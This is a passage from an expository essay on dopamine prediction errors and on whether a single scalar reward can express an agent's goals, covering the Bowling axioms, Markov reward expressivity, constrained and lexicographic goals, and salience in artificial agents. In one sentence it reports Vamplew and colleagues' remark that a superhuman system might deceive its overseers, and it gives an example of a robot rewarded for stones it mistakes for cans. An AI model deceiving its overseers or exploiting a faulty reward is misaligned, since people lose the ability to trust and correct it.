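No single neuron showed which flavour had arrived, so Stalnaker and colleagues trained a computer program on the firing pattern across all 30 neurons. The program could identify the new flavour, but only in the first trials after a switch and only for drops whose flavour had changed. Once the rats had learned to expect the new flavour, the program did no better than chance. This suggests that the pattern reflects an error in predicting the flavour rather than the taste itself.

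The same method worked on brain scans of 23 people who smelled sweet or savoury food odours. When an unexpected odour replaced an equally pleasant one, a program could identify the new odour from midbrain activity about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. But the scans measured blood oxygen, so the signal may not have come from dopamine neurons.

Stalnaker and colleagues favour a theory in which the reward prediction error is one case of a more general error. The brain learns a separate forecast for each feature j of the world, written M(S, j), which is the discounted amount of that feature to expect from state S onwards. Each forecast has its own TD error:

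δⱼ = fⱼ(S′) + γM(S′, j) − M(S, j)

Here fⱼ(S′) is 1 if feature j is present in the next state and 0 otherwise. If fⱼ is instead the amount of reward, the formula becomes the ordinary reward prediction error.

When punch unexpectedly replaces grape, the error is +1 for punch and −1 for grape. These errors would cancel in the average firing rate if neurons signaled both equally well. But firing rates can't fall far, so one version of the theory counts negative errors at a quarter of their size. The total is then 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, which explains why the neurons fired more after both switches.

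These forecasts are useful because a feature's worth can change. If U(j) is what feature j is worth now, then V(S) is the sum over all features of M(S, j) × U(j). If a rat falls ill after drinking something grape-flavored, it can lower U(grape), and every cue that predicts grape immediately loses value. The theory supports prediction errors about things other than reward, but it doesn't support separate rewards, because it still adds everything up into one V.

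Some evidence also suggests that dopamine helps create such forecasts. Stalnaker and colleagues cite an experiment in which artificially activating dopamine neurons when the food arrived overcame blocking, so that rats learned about a new cue even though an old one already predicted the food. When the food later lost its value, the rats responded less to the new cue, so they must have learned something about which food was coming, not just that something good was.

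Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, looked for the source of the predictions, using chocolate and vanilla milk. In healthy rats, dopamine neurons briefly fired more when the flavour changed. After damage to the hippocampus on the same side of the brain, they responded to changes in neither flavour nor amount. After damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, they fired at a high rate both before and after the flavour changed, as if every drop were unexpected, but they did not do this when the amount changed. The orbitofrontal cortex therefore seems to supply predictions of flavour more than predictions of value. This makes it less likely that the flavour response is really a value error.

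Dopamine can also signal errors in predicting cues that have nothing to do with reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine in rats while one neutral cue followed another. Neither cue had been paired with reward, so an ordinary reward prediction error should have been zero, but dopamine in two parts of the striatum varied with how unexpected the cues were.

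### Surprise or a true error?

Schultz interprets the sensory responses as surprise salience instead. One experiment gave monkeys juice on 75 per cent of trials. The prediction error is +0.25 when the juice comes and −0.75 when it does not, and dopamine neurons fired more in the first case and less in the second. When a worthless picture appeared on 75 per cent of trials instead, the neurons responded more to a less expected picture, but did not fire less when the picture was missing. If they were signalling a prediction error about pictures, they should have fired less when the expected picture did not appear.

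This is a good objection to treating the average response as a sensory prediction error. It is weaker against the result from the pattern of firing, because a pure surprise signal would not carry information about which flavour had arrived. Stalnaker and colleagues reply that a missing flavour probably leaves a much weaker trace than a present one. Their experiment cannot separate the two effects, since every switch removed one flavour and added another. Surprise might also amplify ordinary taste responses, which differ slightly from neuron to neuron. Flavour would then be readable from the firing only when it was unexpected, even if no neuron computed an error about flavour.

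### Errors about actions

*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence of a second kind of error. Mice heard a burst of tones and had to go to one side if the tones were mostly low and the other if they were mostly high. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, but barely responded to the reward.

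The researchers suggest that this dopamine signals an action prediction error. If H is how strongly a sound predicts an action, from 0 to 1, the error when the mouse takes that action is 1 − H, and H then rises by a fraction of the error. The error is 0.1 after a familiar sound with H = 0.9, but 1 when the mouse makes the same movement after a new sound with H = 0. As predicted, the signal shrank during training and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, although the movement was the same. Changes in speed and turning angle did not account for the decline.

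The feature-specific model could explain some responses to actions as parts of a reward error. Such a part should depend on how much reward the action predicts, but the signal in the tail did not change with the action's predicted value or with unexpectedly large or small rewards.

The error 1 − H does not include reward, so a mouse that learned only from it would repeat its mistakes as readily as its successes. The researchers propose that the reward prediction error first teaches the mouse which action is rewarded, and the action error then turns that action into a habit. Mice without dopamine neurons projecting to the tail learned more slowly and reached a lower level of performance. Stimulating dopamine axons there during a choice biased mice towards repeating it. These results are strong evidence that dopamine carries an error about something other than reward, but they are not evidence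 that there is more than one reward.

### Separate rewards

The body detects a lack of food and a lack of water in different ways, so there must be separate signals somewhere upstream of dopamine. But the brain could still combine these signals into a single reward before learning from it, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model, which computes one number from many bodily needs. The brain learns from separate rewards only if the needs are still separate when it computes its prediction errors.

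*Reward Bases* proposes that the brain computes a separate prediction error for each type of reward. In its model, the brain learns one value for food and another for water, and weights them by its present needs. (A later section describes artificial agents that work like this.) Because the errors are separate, some dopamine neurons should respond more to food and others more to water. In the feature-specific model, by contrast, every neuron should respond to both because all share the same reward term, R.

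The reanalysis in *Reward Bases* found such a gradient in the 19 neurons from the monkey that received juice and a banana mash. The paper also cites evidence that separate groups of dopamine neurons respond to food and to water in the gut. This is the most direct evidence in mammals for separate rewards, but there is very little of it. Juice and mash also differ in texture and in how the monkey eats them, so neurons that respond to sensory or motor features could produce a similar gradient.

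Other results fit a combined reward at least as well. Schultz describes an experiment in which a monkey's dopamine neurons responded more strongly when it was more likely to get water, and less strongly when another monkey was more likely to get it. The other monkey's chance of getting water seems to have reduced the value of the first monkey's own water. In songbirds, according to The Transmitter, dopamine neurons signal errors in a male's singing. When a female answers his song, they stop responding to the song and to water, and respond to her call instead. The brain could be switching between separate rewards, or a single reward function could give water and song almost no weight while a mate is near.

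Fruit flies have a more obviously divided dopamine system than mammals. In the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, cells that carry odour signals connect to output neurons that drive the fly to approach or avoid things. The output neurons lie in compartments, each with its own dopamine neurons, and dopamine in one compartment changes the connections there. A connection weakens if the odour comes just before the dopamine and strengthens if it comes just after. Schultz reports about 130 dopamine neurons for reward and 12 for punishment. In mammals, a single dopamine axon branches across a large area of the striatum, which makes it harder to keep many signals separate.

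Even so, separate compartments need not mean separate goals. In *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, Jiang and Litwin-Kumar (2021) built a network with 20 dopamine neurons and separate inputs for reward and punishment. In their first experiments, they trained it to produce one number, positive for odours to approach and negative for odours to avoid, without specifying what the dopamine neurons should signal. The neurons developed varied responses, and a reward prediction error appeared only in their combined activity. The variety among the fly's dopamine neurons is therefore not evidence for more than one reward, because training on a single number can produce it. The fly's anatomy is still good evidence for several learning signals, and its separate inputs for reward and punishment are some evidence for more than one reward.

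### The case for keeping a single error

Schultz defends the original theory mainly by arguing that the reward prediction error response "varies across neurons in only a single scalar parameter". If one neuron simply responds twice as strongly as another, both carry the same information. Schultz attributes most of the other variation to separate signals that are smaller and slower. For example, some dopamine neurons change their firing for a second or more during large arm movements, but not during small, precise ones.

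That would explain the results about movement, but not Dabney's. In Dabney's data, neurons differed in the size of reward at which their response crossed zero, and doubling a response does not change that size. An earlier review by Schultz, *Updating dopamine reward signals*, was also more cautious. It described the signal as uniform in its time course but varied in many other ways.

New evidence about the brain's wiring gives the original theory more support. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that stimulating one type of neuron in the nucleus accumbens of mice caused a burst of dopamine neuron activity followed by a slightly larger dip, which amounts to calculating γV′ − V. When the stimulation continued at a constant rate, dopamine activity settled below its usual level, and it fell further when the stimulation was stronger. The formula predicts both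 results. If V stays at 1 and γ is 0.9, the error is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and if V stays at 2, it is −0.2. Untrained mice showed the same kind of response, so the circuit does not depend on learning the task.

The result does not rule out every rival theory. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) quotes Vijay Namboodiri, whose theory is that dopamine marks an event as important enough for the brain to look back for its cause. His theory predicted dopamine release better than the classic model in 11 tests, although Joe Paton says adjusted versions of the classic model can explain most of the same data.

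The circuit also accounts for only part of the TD error, because it produces γV′ − V but not the reward term, R. Daw told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value. Until researchers can trace R to its source, they cannot say whether it reaches the dopamine neurons as one number or several.

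## What a single reward number can and cannot express

Even if the brain's reward signal starts out as several numbers, an artificial agent might need only one, because a designer could combine them. The designer needs to know whether one number per step can express the goal. Work since 2021 has established fairly precisely when it can. One number is enough if the goal meets five conditions, but some goals that people might want to give an agent do not meet them.

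### Two hypotheses about reward

Sutton's reward hypothesis, from the first section, is that an agent can pursue any goal by maximising the expected sum of a scalar (single-number) reward.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that abilities associated with intelligence, such as perception, language and social skill, arise because they help an agent maximise reward in a complex world. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. Even an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects might study tides, persuade people to help and found a company to collect more.

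Either hypothesis could be true without the other. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might become intelligent even if no reward can express certain goals. And even if rewards can express every goal, agents trained on them might never learn to talk.

Silver and colleagues also note that a designer can produce any behaviour by rewarding exactly that. For example, a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the prescribed action, and 0 otherwise, makes the prescribed policy the best one. A single number can therefore express any one fixed way of acting. Difficulties arise when the goal is a ranking of many policies, a limit, or a choice among several acceptable policies.

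Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) traces Silver and colleagues' claim about intelligence to radical behaviourism and to economists' picture of people as pure maximisers, but an idea with doubtful origins can still be true. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) makes a better objection, that the claim is too vague to mean much. Silver and colleagues guarantee nothing about how much experience an agent would need, so an agent that failed to become intelligent would not refute them.

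### The case for several numbers

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that agents might become intelligent by maximising reward, but argue that the reward should be a vector, with a separate number for each objective. They agree that a single number is enough for learning and imitation. They doubt that it is enough for the full human use of language, where a speaker may want to persuade someone now without losing their trust later. This example is not very strong, because lost trust also lowers future reward, which an agent with a single reward number can take into account.

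A weighted sum, which Silver and colleagues had offered as a way to combine objectives, can exclude a balanced option whatever the weights. Suppose a delivery robot has three routes, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and safety. A designer who wants the lower of the two scores to be as high as possible would choose the third route. But if speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no weight selects the third route.

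This limit applies to weighted sums but not to every single-number reward. The designer could instead reward each trip with the lower of its two scores, which gives 0, 0 and 4. This is harder when the scores build up over many steps, because the robot must then keep track of both totals. If only averages over many trips matter, the robot can do better by alternating between the two extreme routes, for an average of (5, 5).

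Vamplew and colleagues also point out that a single number is a vector with one entry, so methods for vectors are more general. But an agent can take only one action at a time, so it needs a rule for ranking vectors. If that ranking meets the five conditions below, a single number can express it.

Some of their arguments are practical. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, whereas an agent trained only on the sum has to start again. The first agent can also show people which trade-off it made, so they can correct it. These are good reasons to keep the objectives separate during learning (a later section covers the methods), but they do not show that one number cannot express the goal.

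Vamplew and colleagues compare the pebble collector to the hypothetical AI that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They recommend separate objectives for safety and ethics, with people reviewing the results. This helps only if the designer has thought of the right objectives and can measure them. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superhuman system might still deceive its overseers.

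### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the reward hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, it always leads to a better gamble. The preferences have to satisfy five axioms:

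- Completeness: the goal ranks any two options or counts them as equally good. The designer of a self-driving taxi breaks this axiom by having no view at all on how much delay is worth a given saving of energy.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in a circle. The monkeys in the six-cue experiment passed a test of this.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option does not change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer "heads an apple, tails chocolate" to "heads a banana, tails chocolate".
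- Continuity: if an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana. The utility curves for juice relied on such points of indifference.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step at the start of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which may depend on the step. If tea is better than coffee by 4 units and γ is 0.9, then walking to the kitchen and having tea is better than walking to the kitchen and having coffee by 3.6 units.

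The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if each history can be given a utility u such that the preferred gamble is always the one with the higher average utility.

Turning this utility into a reward for each step is easy. The reward for a new step is the amount by which it raises the utility:

reward for step t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

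These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Most reinforcement learning instead uses a "Markov" reward, which depends only on the latest step.

The fifth axiom closes this gap. For any step t and any two histories A and B that could follow it,

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Now let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0. Then u(t, then B) is just u(t), the utility of the single step. Calling this r(t) and rearranging gives

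u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

This is the first section's formula for the return, except that the discount factor can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward of this kind exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms. They also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

Without the fifth axiom, a Markov reward may be unable to express even a simple goal. Suppose a kitchen robot serves lunch on two days and should not serve the same dish twice. Serving soup and rice in either order has a utility of 1, and repeating a dish has a utility of 0. The first four axioms hold because these utilities exist. But a Markov reward has to give soup and rice one number each. Rice would need the higher number to be the better choice after soup, and soup would need it to be the better choice after rice, which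 is impossible for any γ.

### Enlarging the state

The usual reply to such examples is to give the agent a memory. If the robot's state includes yesterday's dish, the designer can give a reward of 1 for serving something different, and the reward again depends only on the latest step.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) started the debate about what reward can express. It considers three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each, it proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do. If the agent remembers its first move, it can be rewarded for repeating it. Adding memory in this way handles many of the paper's examples.

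In another example, the agent moves between two states and must use a different action in each, but it can choose which action to use in which state. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, then both actions must be optimal in each state, so using the same action in both states is also optimal. This is the same difficulty as in the lunch problem. Bowling and colleagues confirm that the example breaks the fifth axiom, and they cite follow-up work that solves it by adding information to the state.

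Abel and colleagues also describe cases where two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so no reward can rank one above the other. Bowling and colleagues exclude preferences between such policies from the start because the policies produce the same history. That seems right for a fixed environment, but a designer who is unsure about the environment might care what the agent would do in that state.

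To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. Some of the sets were inexpressible in nearly every setting, and the share was larger when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Real goals are not random sets, so the experiment does not show how often a designer's goal would be inexpressible.

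The same paper presents a fairly fast algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward for a task or establishes that none exists. But the algorithm needs a full description of the environment. Even if a reward can express a task in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both.

Adding memory also gives the agent more to learn. If the robot must not repeat any of its last six lunches and has ten dishes to choose from, its memory has a million possible states, and it may have to learn what to do in each. An agent can often use less memory by storing only what the goal requires. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes "reward machines", which attach a small automaton to the reward function to track progress through a task. For "fetch the key, then open the door", the automaton only has to record whether the agent has the key.

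### A limit on risk

Memory does not help if a goal breaks one of the first four axioms. The best-known examples are constrained goals, in which the agent maximises one reward function while others restrict what it may do (*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, 2020).

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, give the example of an animal that has to gather food while keeping its risk within a survival budget. Suppose foraging brings 10 units of food and carries a 0.2 risk of meeting a predator, staying home brings nothing and is safe, and the expected risk may not exceed 0.1. An animal that forages with probability p gets 10p units of food on average at a risk of 0.2p. The limit caps p at 0.5, so the best plan is to choose at random, foraging half the time.

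The obvious way to turn this into one number is to subtract a penalty for risk, so the reward is food − λ × risk. The table shows the result for three values of λ (lambda).

| Plan | Food | Risk | Total if λ = 40 | Total if λ = 50 | Total if λ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forage half the time | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Always forage | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

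When the weight is below 50, always foraging is best, and when it is above 50, staying home is best. At exactly 50, all plans are equally good, including the one that breaks the limit. No weight makes the mixture uniquely best.

No reward formula can give a mixture of foraging and staying home a higher average reward than the better of the two, because the mixture's average always lies between theirs.

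The animal's goal violates the Independence axiom. Staying home is better than always foraging, which breaks the limit. But the preference reverses when both options are mixed half and half with staying home. The first mixture is still staying home, while the second is foraging half the time, which is better because it brings food and stays within the limit.

Continuity also fails. Foraging half the time is better than foraging a quarter of the time, which is better than always foraging. Continuity requires some mixture of the best and worst plans to be exactly as good as the middle one. But a mixture with any chance of "always forage" exceeds the limit of half, which makes it worse than the middle plan, and a mixture with no chance of it is just the best plan. Bowling and colleagues show the same two failures with a slightly different example.

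A defender of scalar reward can reply that the problem is the odd goal, not the reward. If the coin comes up "forage", the animal faces a risk of 0.2, twice its limit. If it then applied the same goal again, it would refuse to go and would toss the coin again. Independence rules out this inconsistency. But limits on average risk are common in human institutions. A regulator may cap a factory's average emissions without caring which days are worse, and that doesn't seem irrational.

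A defender could also reproduce the behaviour by having the state record whether the animal foraged yesterday, and giving a reward of 10 for foraging after a day at home but −100 for foraging two days in a row. The animal will then forage every other day, at an average risk of 0.1. However, the designer has to work out the right behaviour before writing a reward that produces it. If the risk of foraging fell to 0.1, the original goal would allow the animal to forage every day, but this reward would still keep it at home half the time.

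It may be more natural to include the animal's food store in the state. Food is then worth more than the risk of foraging when the store is empty, and less when it is full. An animal with this reward forages when it is hungry, which might well be about half the time, without ever choosing at random.

### Two kinds of caution

Attitudes to risk are a similar case, and the two sides are partly talking about different things. Silver and colleagues write that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse goals. This is true when the caution comes from a concave utility curve, like the monkeys' caution with large amounts of juice. Such a preference satisfies Independence. The reward for each drop of juice depends on how much the agent already has, so the state has to include the total so far.

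Independence fails for an agent that maximises its average return minus a penalty for variance. Suppose the penalty is 4 times the variance. The agent prefers a certain return of 2 to a certain return of 1. Now suppose each option is mixed, half and half, with a certain 1. The first becomes an even chance of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its score is 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. The second is still a certain 1, with a score of 1, so the agent now prefers it. Independence doesn't allow a preference to reverse when both options are mixed with the same third option in the same proportion.

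Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem in a similar example to a violation of the fifth axiom, and say that enlarging the state solves it. In their example, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. With a large penalty on variance, the best plan is to choose the opposite of the first number, so that the total is always 1. An agent that remembers the first number can learn this plan from an ordinary reward. But that reward doesn't reproduce the full ranking of plans, which still violates Independence.

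### What extra numbers add

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, showed that reward vectors can express tasks that single numbers cannot if the designer also sets a minimum for the total of each number in the vector. A policy is acceptable if it meets every minimum.

Miura gives the agent that has to use a different action in each of two states a reward of (1, −1) for the second action and (0, 0) for the first. If the agent alternates between the states forever and the discount factor is 0.9, the first number totals 10 when the agent always uses the second action, 0 when it never does, and about 5 when it does so in only one state. The second number's total is the negative of the first's. The minimum totals are 2 for the first number and −8 for the second. Using the second action in only one state meets both minimums, with totals of about 5 and −5. Never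 using it falls below the first minimum, and always using it falls below the second.

In this example, the second number is the first with its sign changed, so it gives the agent no new information about what it did. The gain comes from the rule for judging the totals, which sets two limits that together require a total between 2 and 8.

Miura proves that this method can pick out any set of acceptable policies, as long as the policies involve no randomness and no acceptable policy behaves the same as an unacceptable one. It needs at most one reward number for each unacceptable policy. That can still be a lot, because four states and three actions allow 81 policies, but one limit can often exclude several policies at once.

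The result does not cover agents that act at random. An agent that tosses a coin at every step also gets totals of 5 and −5, so it meets both limits without reliably using a different action in each state. No limit on average totals could exclude it, because on average it takes each action in each state as often as an agent that follows each acceptable policy half the time. For this task, one reward number and a memory of the last action would work better than a vector.

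### Strict priorities

Some people want safety to come before everything else. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies such goals, called lexicographic because they rank outcomes the way a dictionary orders words. The first number determines the ranking, and the second matters only if there is a tie.

Suppose one plan brings 10 units of food with a 0.001 risk of disaster, and another brings 1 unit with no risk. A lexicographic agent, which puts safety before any amount of food, takes the second plan. An agent that subtracts a penalty of λ times the risk makes the same choice if λ is above 9,000, because the penalty then outweighs the 9 extra units. But no finite λ gives safety absolute priority in every situation, because the agent will always accept a small enough risk for 9 more units. If λ is 9 million, for example, it will accept any risk below one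 in a million.

These goals satisfy Independence but violate Continuity, because any chance of disaster, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe option. Melvin Hausner proved in the 1950s that without Continuity, the other von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms lead to utilities that are vectors compared in dictionary order. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to agents that act over many steps.

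In the main case, there is one kind of disaster, and two numbers are enough to express utility. A safe history has a utility of (0, total reward), and a disaster has a utility of (−1, 0), no matter how much reward the agent had already collected. Today's reward therefore counts only in proportion to the chance that the future stays safe. If the chance of a later disaster is 0.1, 10 units of food today add only 9 to the second number.

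Lexicographic goals are in some respects easier to work with than constrained ones. They always have a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. With constraints, the best policy may have to be random and may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute this difference to constrained goals violating Independence as well as Continuity.

An agent with strict priorities will give up any amount of the second reward for the slightest gain in the first. The foraging animal would never leave home, unless starvation also counted as a disaster. In the real world, almost every action changes the risk of disaster a little, so exact ties would be rare and the second reward would hardly ever affect the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priorities may be uncommon in practice, and that a single number may be enough when the environment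 is known and fixed. In the food example, a λ of 10,000 gives the right choice as long as any two plans with different risks differ by at least 0.001 and no plan offers more than 10 units of food.

### Aims that cannot be compared

Completeness is perhaps the hardest axiom to defend as a requirement on all goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions whether a walk on the beach and a breakfast can be measured on the same scale, and notes that some philosophers doubt that happiness and justice can be. It recommends that researchers keep using rewards but remember which kinds of goals the axioms exclude.

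An agent always does something, but its choice need not show that it prefers one option to another. If a person valued a walk and a breakfast exactly equally, a slightly better breakfast should settle the choice. For many people it would not, which suggests that they regard the two as incomparable, not equal. An agent with one reward number cannot represent this, so if the two options had equal reward, the smallest improvement to the breakfast would make it choose the breakfast.

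A reward vector at least lets the designer leave the comparison between objectives open. Vamplew and colleagues describe an automated factory in which a parrot gets loose, and the system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. They suggest that, if there is time, the system should ask a responsible person or shut down safely. If the parrot is flying towards the machinery, there may not be time, and the system then has to act on some ranking of the two. A single-reward agent could also learn to ask for help, but only if its designer had already decided how bad a wrong choice is compared with an interruption.

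### The argument from biology

Vamplew and colleagues also cite evolution as support for reward vectors. Animals have separate drives for food, water, warmth and sex, and different needs dominate at different times. An animal must respond to pain immediately, for example, but can go hungry for hours or days. They conclude that no single reward signal could combine these drives.

Having many drives does not refute the reward hypothesis, as its critics Hamidi and Deacon agree. Keramati and Gutkin's drive formula combines many bodily needs into one reward that changes with the animal's state, and it could make pain urgent by giving it a steep penalty.

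Hamidi and Deacon rely on two harder cases instead. One is that the body has lethal limits, so a drive may act more like a minimum to meet than a quantity to maximise. The animal would then have a constrained goal, which breaks Independence. But a lethal limit need not impose such a constraint, because death also ends all future reward, which already gives an agent with a single reward number a reason to stay well away from the limit. The argument holds only if animals have a cap on expected risk, which Hamidi and Deacon infer from physiology, not from animals' choices.

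Hamidi and Deacon also argue that Completeness fails because evolution has no single scale of success. Grass and grasshoppers both survive, and neither is better than the other. This argument seems weaker to me than the one about limits, because the axiom concerns the preferences behind one goal. A grasshopper might still be able to rank all its own options, even if nobody can rank grass against grasshoppers.

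As the previous section explained, the feature-specific prediction errors of dopamine neurons are evidence only against the idea that the brain computes a single prediction error, although Hamidi and Deacon also cite them as a challenge to scalar reward.

Choice experiments could provide better evidence. An animal with a cap on expected risk should refuse a risky food source, but prefer it to a safe one once the experimenter mixes both with the same safe option. Such a reversal would not prove that a cap exists, because people make similar reversals in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, and distorted probabilities could explain them without any cap. Trained monkeys distort probabilities too, so an experimenter would have to measure the distortion first. Irrational choices also need not imply an irrational goal, as Bowling and colleagues point out.

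## Where each component belongs in an artificial agent

A designer who uses one reward number per step still has to decide what counts towards it. Schultz holds that only value makes an event rewarding. This suggests that only value should count towards the number, and that the sensory and attentional components belong elsewhere in the agent. The table lists the closest counterpart of each component, though none matches exactly.

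| Component of a reward event | Closest counterpart in an artificial agent |
|---|---|
| Sensory | The observation, the state that the agent builds from it, and the inputs to the reward function |
| Physical salience | The size of the input numbers, which designers usually rescale |
| Novelty and surprise salience | Exploration bonuses, learning rates that rise with surprise, prioritised replay |
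| Motivational salience | Attention that the agent learns from reward |
| Value | The reward function for primary rewards, the value function for learned ones |

### Two sets of senses

An agent's observation is its raw input at one step, such as a camera image. Its state is the information it works out from its observations and uses to choose actions. If two corridors look the same to the can-collecting robot, for example, it has to remember where it came from to know which one it is in.

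Schultz counts the sensory component as external, but an agent's state is only partly external, because reward can shape it. When a neural network estimates values, each prediction error passes back through its layers and changes how it represents its input. Alexander and Gershman (2021), in *Representation learning with reward prediction errors*, propose that dopamine has a similar effect in the brain. In the usual learning rule, an error changes only the weight between a cue and a prediction, but in theirs it also changes what each unit responds to.

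In one simulation, each unit responded at a certain time after a cue. During training, the response times clustered closer to the cue, and the units active soon after it became more precise, much like neurons recorded in the putamen (part of the striatum). The original dopamine theory needed a separate marker for each instant after a cue. In this model, the units serve as the markers and still exist from the start, but learning adjusts when they respond.

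The reward function also needs sensors. The robot's designer may write "+1 for each can", which requires a way to detect cans. If a scale in the bin counts any object of the right weight, the robot will also get reward for stones of that weight. An animal uses mostly the same senses to find juice and to value it, whereas an artificial agent's reward function often has information that the agent lacks. In a driving simulator, for example, the reward function can use the exact position of every car.

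Errors in the two sets of senses have different effects. A blurred camera makes a robot worse at finding cans, but if its counter wrongly counts stones as cans, the robot may learn to find stones very well.

Physical salience has no good counterpart in an artificial agent. A neural network does respond more strongly to larger input numbers, so the same distance can have more effect in millimetres than in metres. But this difference comes only from the choice of units, and designers usually rescale the inputs to remove it.

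### Value in two places

Schultz uses "value" for both the reward function's output for juice and the value function's estimate for a light that predicts juice. One word is enough for an experimenter because both are measured the same way, by offering the monkey choices.

A designer needs to distinguish reward from value estimates because changing them has different effects. If someone doubles the robot's reward for a can, its goal changes, and it will risk running down its battery more often for as long as the new rule applies. If someone instead raises the robot's estimate of the value of searching with a low battery, the robot will run out of power a few times and the estimate will fall again.

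The match is also imperfect because an ordinary value function forecasts a single reward, whereas Subramanian and colleagues argue that value signals in the brain may concern several. In an experiment they cite, flashes of light taught songbirds to avoid a place but did not change their singing, while bursts of noise changed their singing but not their choice of place. If both events simply lowered one reward number, each should have discouraged whatever the bird had just done. The birds may have separate rewards for singing and movement, or a single reward with limits on which actions each event can affect.

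### A dull lever and a flashing one

A designer must decide whether salience should be part of the reward or only control how fast the agent learns. Suppose an agent can press a dull lever that gives a reward of 1.0 or a flashing lever that gives 0.6, and its designer wants the flashing to have some effect.

The simplest design adds a permanent bonus of 0.5 to the reward for the flashing lever. That lever is then worth 1.1, so the agent learns to prefer it. More training never reverses this preference, because it only makes the agent's estimates more accurate, and the flashing lever is the correct choice under the agent's reward function.

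In a second design, flashing raises only the learning rate, which is 0.5 for the flashing lever and 0.1 for the dull one. If both estimates start at 0, then after n presses of each lever the estimate is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) for the flashing lever and 1 − 0.9ⁿ for the dull one.

| Presses of each lever | Estimate for the dull lever | Estimate for the flashing lever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
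| 8 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

The flashing lever leads at first, but the dull lever overtakes it after nine presses of each. Both estimates end up correct.

This result depends on the agent pressing both levers. An agent that starts with the flashing lever and always chooses the lever with the higher estimated value will never try the dull one. If it picks a lever at random one time in ten, it will press the dull lever about once in 20 presses and need around 180 presses to correct its mistake. Keeping salience out of the reward therefore does not guarantee good choices, because the agent also needs to explore.

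A third design uses a bonus that starts at 0.5 and shrinks by 10% with each press. If both levers have a learning rate of 0.1, the dull lever's learned value now overtakes the flashing lever's after six presses of each. If the bonus shrinks by 1% each time, this takes 32 presses of each. The flashing lever remains the better choice until the bonus falls below 0.4, the difference between the two payments. Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Dopamine*, make the general point that novelty bonuses can harm behaviour if they do not fade quickly enough.

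If the flashing lever were in another room, a bonus could give the agent a reason to go there, but a high learning rate could not, because it only affects how much the agent learns from an outcome it already has. Kakade and Dayan note that a novelty bonus lets an animal plan several visits to a new place and try different actions there.

There is also a case for bonuses that never disappear for good, since the levers' rewards might change. Kakade and Dayan describe a method of Sutton's that adds to a state's estimated value a bonus proportional to the time since the agent last visited it. With a bonus of 0.01 per step, the agent would check the flashing lever about once in 40 presses. Each check would reduce the agent's total reward by 0.4, or about 0.01 per press on average, and the agent would notice if the lever began to give a reward of 2. Unlike the permanent bonus for flashing, this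 bonus goes back to zero after every visit.

### Learning more from surprises

In the Pearce-Hall theory of attention, recent surprise sets the learning rate. This rule works well when surprise means the agent has something to learn. When an outcome is purely random, the agent keeps being surprised, so its learning rate stays high.

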